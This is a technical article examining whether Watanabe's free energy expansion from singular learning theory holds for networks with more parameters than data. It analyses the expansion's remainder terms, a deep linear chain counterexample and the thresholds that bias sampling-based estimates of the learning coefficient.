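# Do small learning coefficients justify Watanabe's free energy expansion when a network has more parameters than data?

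## The expansion and the argument for using it with more parameters than data

Singular learning theory is the branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings make exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the usual example. Sumio Watanabe worked out the theory in the 2000s. Its central result is an expansion, a formula for how the free energy (a score for a whole model on a data set) grows with the size of the data set. Where older formulas use the number of parameters, Watanabe's uses the learning coefficient λ, which can be far smaller.

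Watanabe proved the expansion for a model whose size stays fixed as the number of samples grows. Researchers also use it on networks with more parameters than training samples, which is a different situation. A natural defence is that the learning coefficients estimated in trained networks are tiny next to both the parameter count and the sample count, so perhaps these networks behave like small models and the expansion still holds. Whether this defence works depends on the expansion's error term.

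### Models, losses and the free energy

A model here is a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each setting w of d real parameters. For a neural network, w is the list of weights. The data are n independent input–output pairs from some unknown distribution, and the prior is a probability distribution over w that encodes which settings seem plausible before seeing the data. The training loss L_n(w) is the average negative log-likelihood of w on the n samples. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of L_n(w) over the data distribution, or equivalently the loss on unlimited fresh data. We write w0 for a parameter that minimises L.

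The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood exp(−nL_n(w)) over the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to the data without fixing a parameter. The free energy F_n is the negative natural logarithm of the marginal likelihood, measured in nats.

Statisticians use the free energy mostly to choose between models. If two models start out equally plausible and one has a free energy 3 nats lower on the same data, the odds for it are e³, about 20 to 1. The free energy also determines how well the model predicts. Let G_n be the generalization error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true distribution and the model's averaged prediction after n samples. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, give the identity E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n] − S,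 where S is the entropy of the true distribution. So on average each new sample adds to the free energy the entropy, which no model can avoid, plus the current generalization error. This identity is exact at every n, but a usable formula for F_n itself is harder to get.

### The classical penalty and where it breaks

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians that he drafted with AI systems and then edited, goes through the classical derivation. It needs two conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the Fisher information, here the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at w0, must be positive definite, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. A model that meets both is regular. As n grows, the integral over parameters then concentrates in a region around w0 of width about 1/√n. Inside that region the log-likelihood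 is nearly quadratic, so the integral is a Gaussian one and contributes a factor (2π/n)^(d/2), divided by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. Taking minus the log leaves

F_n = nL_n(w0) + (d/2) log n + a bounded remainder.

The Bayesian information criterion, the standard method for balancing a model's fit against its number of parameters, penalizes each parameter by half of log n, or about 3.5 nats at n = 1,000.

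With more parameters than data the derivation fails, as an example with one data point shows. Suppose the input is (1, 1), the target is 1 and the model is linear with two weights. Up to constants the loss is ½(w1 + w2 − 1)². Its matrix of second derivatives has a 1 in every entry, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the determinant is 0, and a Gaussian formula built on this matrix divides by zero. Every point on the line w1 + w2 = 1 fits perfectly, and only the prior distinguishes between them. In general, n numerical targets can constrain at most n directions, so a model with d parameters has at least d − n flat directions at a perfect fit. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) give this reason for rejecting the classical criterion when d exceeds n in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*.

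In linear regression, the error in the classical penalty can be computed exactly. Take 1,000 weights with independent standard normal priors, noise of variance one, and 100 samples whose inputs are mutually orthogonal with squared length 1,000 (random inputs with unit-variance coordinates approximately satisfy this condition). The classical penalty is 500 × log 100, or 2,303 nats. The true excess of the free energy over nL_n(w0), averaged over the noise and over true weights drawn from the prior, is (n/2) log(1 + d) = 50 × log 1,001, or 345 nats, so the classical penalty is more than six times too large. The samples carry information about 100 combinations of the weights, and the other 900 keep their prior and add nothing to the free energy.

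This regression model is not singular, though, because its population loss has a single minimum and curves equally in every direction. The flat directions come from having too few samples and would vanish with more data. In a singular model, the population loss itself has flat directions that no amount of data removes, and Watanabe's theory handles this kind of flatness.

### The learning coefficient and Watanabe's expansion

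The theory uses volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how V(ε) behaves with two losses on two parameters. A uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1 makes the numbers easy to check.

For the loss w1² + w2², the low-loss region is a disc and V(ε) = πε/4, so halving ε halves the volume. The loss w1²w2⁴ is zero along both axes, and V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2), so halving a small ε leaves about 84 per cent of the volume. At ε = 0.0001, the low-loss region has probability 0.00008 for the first loss and 0.19 for the second, though both models have two parameters.

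The learning coefficient λ is the exponent: 1 for the first loss, 1/4 for the second. In general, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The multiplicity m is an integer between 1 and d, and it is 1 in both examples above. Levine's example of a larger value is the loss a²b², for which λ is 1/2 and m is 2. On the same square V(ε) = ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so at ε = 0.0001 the logarithm lifts the volume from 0.01 to 0.056. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. Otherwise λ is at most d/2, and it is strictly smaller whenever a whole curve or surface of parameters attains the minimum.

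Watanabe's expansion puts these two numbers where the parameter count used to be:

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n.

The two middle terms come from −log V(1/n), and the constant c goes into the remainder R_n. The remainder is bounded in probability, which means that for any small probability ε there is a bound M that |R_n| exceeds with probability at most ε, for all large enough n. At a million samples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, so a model with λ = 10 and m = 1 has a complexity term of 138 nats. The formula is excellent if R_n is a few nats, but useless if R_n is several thousand.

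Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, lists the conditions for the expansion: the parameters lie in a compact set, the prior is smooth, the population loss is analytic (locally equal to its power series), and the average of the log-likelihood ratio controls its second moment. He expands the average free energy, while Levine expands the free energy for a single random data set when the model can represent the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues use a local form, which integrates only over a neighbourhood of one minimum and takes λ to be the exponent for that neighbourhood. They leave out the log log n term and write the error as smaller than log log n, which can be right only when m = 1.

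In all of these, the model, the prior and the true distribution are fixed first, which also fixes d. The bound M is chosen next and may depend on all of them, and n grows only after M is fixed.

### Two meanings of overparameterized

Hodgkinson and colleagues use "overparameterized" for a model with more parameters than data. Nagayasu and Watanabe use it for a model that is larger than the process that generated the data, regardless of the number of samples. The difference matters because some of the most encouraging theorems are about the second kind of overparameterization.

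Nagayasu and Watanabe prove one. They assume that a ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs) generated the data, and that the learner is a larger ReLU network. The ordinary theory does not cover this case, because ReLU functions have kinks and so are not analytic. Suppose the true network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, which makes 61 parameters, and the learner has 1,000 hidden units, which makes 12,001. If the inputs are bounded, their theorem gives

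E[F_n] ≤ nS + 30.5 log n + C,

and 30.5 is half of 61. The learner's 12,001 parameters do not enter the coefficient at all. Without any condition on the inputs the coefficient rises to 528, because each unneeded unit in this hidden layer adds a half, but even that is far below 6,000.

With a million samples, this learner has many more parameters than it needs but far fewer parameters than data. With 1,000 samples, it also has more parameters than data. The regression model above has ten times as many parameters as data but needs all of them.

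The theorem holds for every n, but it doesn't settle whether the expansion is justified when a network has more parameters than data. Nagayasu and Watanabe leave the constant C unspecified, and it can depend on the size of the learner. In their construction, the spare units stay harmless because their weights and biases satisfy certain inequalities. Under a prior that treats units independently, the probability that all the spare units satisfy them shrinks geometrically with the number of spare units, and C has to be large enough to account for this. C can therefore be very large even when the coefficient of log n is small.

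### The argument in four steps

There is no known text that states the small-coefficient defence from start to finish. It is implicit in the way people move from the theorem to actual networks. Written out, it runs:

1. In singular models λ replaces d/2 as the coefficient of log n.
2. In trained networks the estimated coefficient λ̂ is far below both d/2 and n.
3. The error of the expansion depends on λ and not on d.
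4. So the expansion applies to these networks even though d exceeds n.

Step 1 is Watanabe's theorem, which nobody disputes when its conditions hold. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) draws the usual conclusion from it, that a singular model can be much more compressible than its parameter count suggests.

Step 2 is to measure λ. The estimate λ̂ comes from a sampler that explores parameters near the trained ones and records how much the loss rises on average. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested it on deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices, because an exact formula for λ exists there. The estimates matched the formula up to 100 million parameters, so a large d does not by itself make the estimate inaccurate. The size of λ relative to n matters because the theory also predicts a generalization error of about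 λ/n. For the 12,001-parameter learner at n = 1,000, using d/2 for λ gives an absurd 6 nats per sample, while using 30.5 gives a reasonable 0.03.

Step 3 is the unstated premise, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Watanabe's theorem does not establish it, because the theorem bounds the remainder for one model at a time and does not cover how that bound changes from a small model to a large one. The premise is appealing because the usual rule for regular models is that n should be much larger than d, and if λ is a sort of effective parameter count, the rule ought to become that n should be much larger than 2λ. But λ does not determine the remainder. The losses w² and (1000w)² both have λ = 1/2, yet the low-loss volume of the second is 1,000 times smaller, so for large n its free energy is higher by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This difference arises with a single parameter. Anyone defending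 the expansion this way needs a reason why such differences do not add up over millions of parameters, and a small λ is not obviously one.

Several authors write as if step 4 were settled. Lau and colleagues write that the approximation "holds even for singular models such as neural networks", which is true of a fixed network as n grows. They then estimate λ̂ for ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Furman and Lau describe λ as completely replacing the parameter count in the formula for generalization error. Levine opens with a puzzle about networks large enough to fit random labels, cites a two-layer construction with more parameters than data points, and presents Watanabe's theorem as the precise answer for Bayesian prediction. He does not ask whether the theorem, which keeps d fixed as n goes to infinity, covers the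 puzzle's case of d above n. Lau and colleagues and Furman and Lau mostly want λ̂ as a measure of complexity, which does not require the full free energy.

Some writers do mention the reliance on large n. A comment under *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a forum post that popularised the theory, defends disregarding the choice of prior because the prior matters less in the large-data limit. Hodgkinson and colleagues argue that the prior matters more for networks that fit their data perfectly, because the likelihood cannot distinguish between the perfect fits. While introducing their own criterion, they also note briefly that the criteria built on singular learning theory rely on the large-data limit, but they do not work out how large the error gets. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) states more directly that those criteria assume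 large data and small models, and fail when the model is overparameterized.

Watanabe does not claim the result for networks with more parameters than data. He writes that the limit physicists often take, in which the number of variables goes to infinity, may not exist for layered networks. He leaves the question of how to examine these models at large scale for future study.

*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, another forum post, makes the most concrete attack on the premise. It considers a two-layer network with 128 hidden units and 256 parameters that learns the constant function zero from one-dimensional Gaussian inputs. The loss splits into a series of components whose sizes fall off exponentially, and at n samples only the first few are large enough to matter. The author concludes that λ̂ stays below the true λ until n is roughly exponential in the size of the model.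 Until then, the free energy should grow like the cube of log n, rather than in proportion to log n as the expansion predicts. This growth law is a heuristic, and a sampling experiment agrees with it, though the author warns that such sampling is finicky. The post also gave λ as 64, but commenters and Watanabe pointed out that it is much smaller, and the author accepted this while keeping the main point. The correction weakens the claim, because λ̂ would reach a smaller λ at a smaller n. Without a firm value for λ, the sample size at which the expansion becomes accurate stays uncertain.

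## How the expansion is derived and what its remainder contains

The sample size at which the expansion becomes accurate depends on its remainder, and the derivation shows where each piece of the remainder comes from. It begins by splitting the fit from the complexity. Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) be the population loss above its minimum, and let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) be the same difference on the n training samples. With φ for the prior density,

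F_n = nL_n(w0) − log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

This holds exactly for every model and every n. The approximation comes from evaluating the integral. The proof first evaluates it with K in place of K_n, then accounts for the difference between them, which is random because it depends on the sample.

### Changing coordinates

A loss such as w1²w2⁴ is easy to handle because integrals of its powers split into one-dimensional integrals. Most losses don't look like this, but in 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that any analytic loss can be brought into this form by a change of coordinates w = g(u). The theorem is known as resolution of singularities. It may take several overlapping patches of new coordinates, called charts, and in each of them

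K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) u2^(2k2) … ud^(2kd),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u1^h1 u2^h2 … ud^hd|.

The factor |g′(u)| measures how much g stretches volumes, b is a positive function, and the exponents k_j and h_j are nonnegative integers.

For example, substituting w1 = u1 and w2 = u1u2 turns the loss w1² + w2² into u1²(1 + u2²). Since 1 + u2² is never zero, rescaling u1 absorbs it. The map stretches areas by |u1|, so k1 = 1 and h1 = 1, and both exponents of u2 are zero. This chart misses the direction w1 = 0, which a second chart with the two parameters swapped covers. With d parameters, the same substitution takes d charts, and the stretching factor is |u1|^(d−1).

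The learning coefficient λ is the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all charts and all coordinates with k_j above zero. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart whose ratio equals λ. For w1² + w2², λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and for a sum of d squares it is d/2, the value for a regular model. For w1²w2⁴ the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Every resolution of a given loss yields the same λ and m.

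Watanabe lists two rules that make the learning coefficient λ much easier to calculate. If losses depend on separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λs, and the λ of their product is the smallest of their λs. Adding a loss on new parameters therefore raises λ, but multiplying by one never does.

### From the zeta function to the integral

The zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, the prior average of K(w)^z, connects these exponents to the low-loss volume. For K(w) = w1²w2⁴ on the square from −1 to 1, it equals 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). It has poles at z = −1/2 and z = −1/4, where the denominator is zero. The order of a pole is the number of times its factor appears in the denominator. In general, the pole nearest zero lies at −λ and has order m.

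Poles determine volumes because each pole of ζ(z) corresponds to a term of V(ε). If V(ε) were exactly ε^λ, then ζ(z) would be λ/(z + λ), which has a pole of order one at −λ. Each factor of log(1/ε) in V(ε) raises the order by one. The pole nearest zero gives the term that shrinks most slowly. In the example, the pole at −1/4 gives 2ε^(1/4) and the pole at −1/2 gives −ε^(1/2), and these two terms make up all of V(ε).

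The integral then follows from the volume through an exact identity:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ e^(−s) V(s/n) ds, with s running from zero to infinity.

The right-hand side is the average of V(s/n) over an exponential random variable s with mean one, so it mostly looks at losses of about 1/n. Substituting the leading term V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) and taking minus the logarithm gives

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n − log c − log Γ(λ + 1),

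where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial (Γ(λ + 1) = λ! for whole λ). The last two terms do not depend on n and go into the remainder, together with whatever the other poles contribute.

For w1²w2⁴ at n = 10,000, the integral is 0.172. Its negative log is 1.76 nats, while λ log n is 2.30, so the remainder is −0.54. This is the sum of −0.69 from the constant c = 2, 0.10 from the gamma function and 0.05 from the second pole. The expansion works very well here, but the model has only two parameters.

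### Putting the noise back

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend Watanabe's proof to a setting that covers both supervised and reinforcement learning, and they write out the treatment of the noise in detail. In the new coordinates, the loss on the sample takes the form

nK_n = nK − √(nK) ξ_n,

where ξ_n is a random function on the charts. By the central limit theorem, the gap between K and K_n shrinks like 1/√n. When the model stays fixed and n grows, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The change of coordinates is essential at this step. In a regular model with two parameters, ξ_n tends to a different value along each line into w0, so it has no single value at w0 itself. The substitution w2 = u1u2 gives each line its own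 value of u2, which makes the random function continuous.

The noise makes the constant term random but does not change λ or m. For a single data set, F_n minus its three leading terms converges in distribution to a random variable whose law depends on the model and the prior.

Elliott and colleagues also give a bound that holds at finite n. Since √(nK)|ξ_n| is at most nK/2 + ξ_n²/2, the noise changes the free energy by at most half the squared maximum of |ξ_n|, plus the effect of replacing n by n/2 or 3n/2 in the noise-free integral. Once the leading term is accurate, that replacement changes the free energy by at most about λ log 2. The remainder can therefore also grow with the maximum of |ξ_n|.

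The proof shows that this maximum stays bounded as n grows, but it doesn't show how the bound depends on d. It covers the parameter set with finitely many patches, expands the random function in a power series on each one, and adds up bounds on the coefficients. With 1,000 parameters, a power series has 501,501 terms of degree two or less. Covering a d-dimensional cube with cubes of half the side takes 2^d smaller cubes. Both counts are finite, which is all the proof needs for a fixed model. The true maximum may be far below the sum, but we can't tell from this proof.

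### What the proof requires

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects Bayesian inference with a universal probability distribution over bit strings, and its appendix states the hypotheses in full.

The theorem requires a compact parameter set whose boundary is defined by analytic inequalities. Compactness keeps the number of charts finite, so their contributions add up to a finite constant c. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a Gaussian prior over all real weights, the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay.

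Resolution of singularities requires the log-likelihood ratio to be analytic in the parameters. The prior density must be a smooth positive function times an analytic one. The prior must also give positive probability to parameters whose loss is above the minimum but arbitrarily close to it. Otherwise, V(ε) would level off at a positive number as ε shrinks, and λ could not be read off as an exponent of ε.

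The remaining condition is relatively finite variance. Let f0(x, w) be the log-likelihood ratio between w0 and w on one sample, with mean K(w). The condition bounds the mean of f0² by a constant times K(w). This lets the proof divide the noise by √K without the quotient diverging near the minimum. Troiani and Murfet note that the condition forces all optimal parameters to make the same predictions.

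A biased-coin model shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model allows only probabilities of heads between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. Then 0.4 and 0.6 fit the population equally well, and K is zero at both. On each flip, their log-likelihoods differ by 0.405 nats, in favor of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Over a million flips, these differences add up to a random total with a standard deviation of about 405 nats, and the free energy depends on which value happens to fit the sample better. With n = 10⁶, log n is 13.8, so the fluctuation is larger than λ log n for any λ that one parameter allows.

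When the model can represent the true distribution exactly, Watanabe's earlier theorem provides the form the proof needs. Real networks trained on real data usually can't, so the condition is an additional assumption, and a small learning coefficient does not show that it holds.

### Which error term is right

Papers describe the expansion's error differently. Watanabe gives O(1), meaning bounded as n grows, for the free energy averaged over data sets. Troiani and Murfet give O_P(1), meaning bounded in probability, for a single random data set. Elliott and colleagues use O_P(1) in their introduction to the theory, but their own formula has an error smaller than log n. Furman and Lau use O(log log ε) for the logarithm of the low-loss volume, and Watanabe uses O(log log n) for the free energy near one minimum.

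The sharp bound on the remainder is O_P(1), which holds when the formula includes the multiplicity term. Without that term, the remainder contains (m − 1) log log n, so O(log log n) is correct, but the smaller error that Lau and colleagues state is correct only if m = 1. An error smaller than log n is also correct, but it is a looser bound. The omitted term matters when m is large. Since m can equal d, the term can reach about 2.6 nats per parameter at a million samples.

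None of these statements gives the remainder's growth rate in d. Because d is fixed as n grows, remainders of 10d nats and d² nats are both O(1). Watanabe remarks in his review that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the constant-order terms can matter at small n, and they treat whether to ignore the remainder as an empirical question.

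### The remainder of a regular model

In a regular model one can write the whole remainder down. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at w0, and suppose the model contains the truth. As n grows with d fixed,

R_n → ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w0) − ½(Z1² + … + Zd²),

where the Z_i are independent standard normal variables that come from the noise. Troiani and Murfet quote a bound on the average that goes back to Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron in 1990. It contains the first three terms but not the noise, which lowers the average by a further d/2.

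Every term is a sum over the d parameters. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of d curvatures, and −log φ(w0) is also a sum of d terms if the prior treats the weights as independent.

For a model with 1,000 parameters, a million samples and a uniform prior on the cube from −1 to 1, the term (d/2) log n is 6,908 nats. The prior density contributes 693 nats to the remainder, the 2π term −919 and the noise −500 on average. If every curvature is 1, the remainder averages −726 nats. It averages 1,577 nats if every curvature is 100 and −3,028 nats if every curvature is 0.01, although the learning coefficient is 500 in all three cases.

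Lau and colleagues call the curvature constant less significant than the exponent, which is correct for a fixed model as n grows, because log n eventually dominates. But if d grows along with n, both terms are proportional to d, and the constant keeps its share of the total. A difference of a few nats can decide a free energy comparison, and an error of a few nats per parameter would be far larger than that.

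These numbers don't yet count against the small-coefficient defence, because they describe a regular model, whose learning coefficient is not small. Suppose instead that the loss depends on only 20 of the 1,000 parameters, and quadratically on those. If the prior treats the parameters as independent, the other 980 integrate to one and drop out of both λ, which is 10, and the remainder, which is a sum of 20 terms. The defence works for such a model, but the question is whether a small λ has to arise this way.

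### The noise when the training set can be memorised

The noise term ξ_n behaves differently when d exceeds n. A network with enough parameters can usually fit its training set at least as well as w0 does, even if it has learned nothing that generalises. At a parameter w where this happens, K_n(w) is zero or negative while K(w) is well above zero. Since nK_n = nK − √(nK) ξ_n, ξ_n must be at least √(nK) there.

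With 50,000 samples and a memorising parameter whose population loss is 0.1 nats above the minimum, ξ_n is at least about 71. Half its square is at least 2,500 nats, which grows in proportion to n for as long as the model can keep memorising. By contrast, in the limit that the theorem describes, the maximum of |ξ_n| stays below some fixed M. Every parameter that fits the sample as well as w0 must then have a population loss within M²/n of the minimum, which largely rules out memorising.

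The proof's step for controlling the noise therefore fails for these networks, whatever λ is. The remainder may still be smaller than 2,500 nats, because the bound is only an upper limit on the effect of the noise, and the memorising parameters may have so little prior probability that they hardly affect the integral.

### A deep chain with λ = 1/2

A learning coefficient can also be small because parameters multiply each other, even though every parameter can still matter. The simplest case is a linear network with one unit per layer, which multiplies its input by w1w2…wd and learns the constant function zero. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is K(w) = w1²w2²…wd². The prior is uniform on the unit cube, so each weight lies between 0 and 1.

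The loss is already a product of powers, with a ratio of 1/2 for every coordinate, so λ = 1/2 and m = d, the largest multiplicity possible. The zeta function is 1/(2z + 1)^d, and its only pole is at z = −1/2 and has order d.

The volume has an exact formula. Minus the logarithm of a uniform variable is an exponential variable with mean one, so V(ε) is the probability that a sum of d such variables is at least T = ½ log(1/ε). That gives

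V(ε) = e^(−T) (1 + T + T²/2! + … + T^(d−1)/(d−1)!).

The asymptotic theory keeps only the last term, e^(−T) T^(d−1)/(d−1)!, which is the largest when T is much bigger than d. Written in powers of log(1/ε), this term has the constant factor c = 1/(2^(d−1) (d−1)!). The free energy expansion includes −log c in its remainder.

At a million samples T is 6.9, and the three quantities compare as follows, in nats.

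| Depth d | Exact −log V(1/n) | Leading term with its constant | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 4.84 | 4.98 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 2.36 | −3.60 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 2.32 | −16.7 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 9.53 | −43.0 |

At depth 20, almost the entire prior has low loss. The average of K over the prior is 3^(−20), about 3 in 10 billion, and a million samples can't distinguish a typical chain from the zero function. The average free energy exceeds its minimum nS by at most n/3^20, or 0.0003 nats. Without its remainder, the expansion gives −43 nats for this excess. A negative excess would mean a volume greater than one, which is impossible for a probability.

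The expansion fails here even with 50,000 samples for every parameter, so the failure is not caused by d exceeding n. The second-to-last term in the exact formula is (d − 1)/T times as large as the last one, so the leading term is accurate only when T is much larger than d, which means log n must be much larger than 2d. At depth 20, reducing the error to 0.65 nats takes about 10³³ samples, even with the constant included. Without the constant, the expansion stays wrong by log(2^19 × 19!), or 52.5 nats, however large n becomes. This permanent error grows faster than d, reaching 428 nats at depth 100, while λ remains 1/2.

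The example is artificial because the unit cube only allows weights that shrink the signal, whereas real networks have many units per layer and initial weights chosen to avoid this. If the weights range from 0 to 2 instead, the exact value at depth 20 rises from 0.00004 to 0.91 nats. The formula still gives −43, because λ and m do not depend on the prior's width.

The same problem can occur with a small multiplicity. If we replace w1² by w1⁴ and keep the other 19 factors and the unit cube, then λ = 1/4 and m = 1, so there is no log log n term. The leading term of V(ε) is 2^19 ε^(1/4), which is about 16,600 at ε = 10⁻⁶, although the true probability is again above 0.9999. The pole at −1/2, which has order 19, contributes the negative terms that bring the total below one. These terms fade as n grows, but the leading term drops below one only when n exceeds 2^76, about 8 × 10²².

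Here the cruder formula, λ log n alone, is more accurate. It gives 3.5 nats, while adding the constant −19 log 2, which makes the formula exact in the limit, gives −9.7 nats.

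## What the estimator measures in a trained network

Both versions of the formula require λ, but nobody can calculate it for a network trained on photographs or text, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The estimate λ̂ can fall far below λ for reasons unrelated to how simple the network is, such as the sampler's settings.

### Average loss near the trained weights

Suppose the low-loss volume V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, and parameters are drawn from the prior reweighted by exp(−nβK(w)), where K is the population loss above its minimum and β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives roughly the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β gives more weight to parameters with higher loss. The loss K of a sampled parameter follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the average loss is λ.

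Lau and colleagues turn this into an estimator for a network with trained weights w*:

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

The average E is over parameters w with density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ that keeps the samples near w*, since the sampler could otherwise drift to unrelated solutions. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this pull leaves the exponent unchanged, under conditions on γ that they have not worked out.

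The estimator's default inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. Watanabe showed that at this temperature the average of nL_n agrees with the free energy in its two leading terms. The same kind of expansion holds for β = β0/log n with any constant β0. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) derives an error of order 1/√log n for several estimators based on it. Going from a thousand samples to a million shrinks an error of this order by a factor of only 1.4. The factor in front of 1/√log n can also depend on d, as the remainder of the expansion can.

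At the default temperature, the sampler draws networks with higher losses than networks drawn from the posterior. At n = 50,000, β is 0.092. If λ̂ is 1,000, the sampled networks' training loss is on average 0.22 nats above the trained network's. If the same coefficient held at β = 1, the rise would be 0.02 nats.

### The four settings

To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches with added noise. The chain starts at w*. With step size η, each step moves the weights by

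(η/2)(−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w))

plus Gaussian noise of variance η in every coordinate, where L_B is the loss on the current batch. The user chooses nβ, γ, the step size and the chain length T.

In principle nβ and γ define the quantity, while the step size and chain length only affect how accurately the sampler computes it. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors, which push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. If the steps are too small or the chain is too short, the loss is still rising and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. In their image-classification experiments they discard the first 90 per cent of each chain.

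λ̂ is sometimes negative because the chain has found weights with a lower loss than w*. A stronger pull toward w* (a larger γ) prevents this, but a very strong one outweighs the gradient of the loss, and the estimate then depends little on the network. Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10 when sampling goes wrong, though they use 100 in two of their experiments. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports γ = 300 and nβ = 10 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

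Chen and Murfet explain that researchers move away from β = 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other temperatures, and they justify this by the freedom to choose β0 in β = β0/log n. But β0 can only change β by a constant factor. If nβ stays at 10 while n grows, β no longer has this form, and the theorem does not apply. The default β = 1/log n gives nβ = 10 only when n is about 36.

### The curvature threshold

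When the training loss is quadratic around w*, one can compute λ̂ exactly. Let h_i be the curvatures, the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of L_n at w*. The sampling distribution is then Gaussian, with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) in direction i, and the average loss rises by ½h_i/(nβh_i + γ) in that direction. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

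A direction contributes nearly ½, as it would to λ in a regular model, when nβh_i is much larger than γ, and almost nothing when nβh_i is much smaller than γ. The estimator therefore counts the directions whose curvature exceeds γ/(nβ) and gives each a weight of one half.

Apart from the factor of one half, this sum is the effective dimension that David MacKay introduced for Bayesian models in the 1990s, with γ/(nβ) as its cutoff. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the effective dimension as the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. It cannot exceed either the number of parameters or the number of numerical targets.

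The learning coefficient has no such cutoff. Suppose a regular model has a million parameters, and its training and population losses both have curvature 1 in 1,000 directions and 10⁻⁸ in the rest. Since every curvature is positive, λ is half the parameter count, or 500,000. With 50,000 samples, the default β and γ = 1, λ̂ is only 523, and raising γ to 100 lowers it to 490. With γ = 1, the 999,000 low-curvature directions would need about two billion samples to contribute half their full amount to λ̂.

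Ignoring those directions is sensible at 50,000 samples, because the data barely constrain them. But λ̂ then counts what the data determine at that sample size, which is different from the learning coefficient in Watanabe's theorem.

The chain length can impose a second threshold. Over T steps, the noise alone gives each weight a variance of about ηT. A direction whose equilibrium variance is larger than this has not reached equilibrium when the chain ends, so it contributes too little to the estimate. This affects directions with nβh_i + γ below about 1/(ηT), or curvature h_i below about 1/(ηTnβ) when γ is small. The table gives both thresholds for published settings, taking β = 1/log n for the first three rows. The calculations assume a quadratic loss and ignore the extra noise from small batches.

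| Experiment | nβ | γ | Threshold from γ | Threshold from chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, about 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 72,400 | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (Lau and colleagues) | 4,620 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.36 |
| ReLU network on handwritten digits (Lau and colleagues) | 5,450 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Pythia-6.9B, step size 10⁻⁴ (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 30 | 10 |
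| Pythia-6.9B, step size 10⁻⁵ (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 30 | 100 |

In each row, the larger threshold matters most. For ResNet18, the larger threshold comes from the chain length and is more than a thousand times the one from γ. If the quadratic picture is roughly right, the ResNet18 estimates undercount every direction with curvature below about 0.36. This may be harmless when comparing training runs under the same settings, as Lau and colleagues do, but it matters a great deal if someone reads the estimate as λ.

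The estimator is even more likely to miss directions in which the loss is flatter than quadratic. A direction where the loss grows like w⁴ should contribute 1/4 to the learning coefficient, but at nβ = 10 and γ = 300 it contributes only 0.0003 to the estimate.

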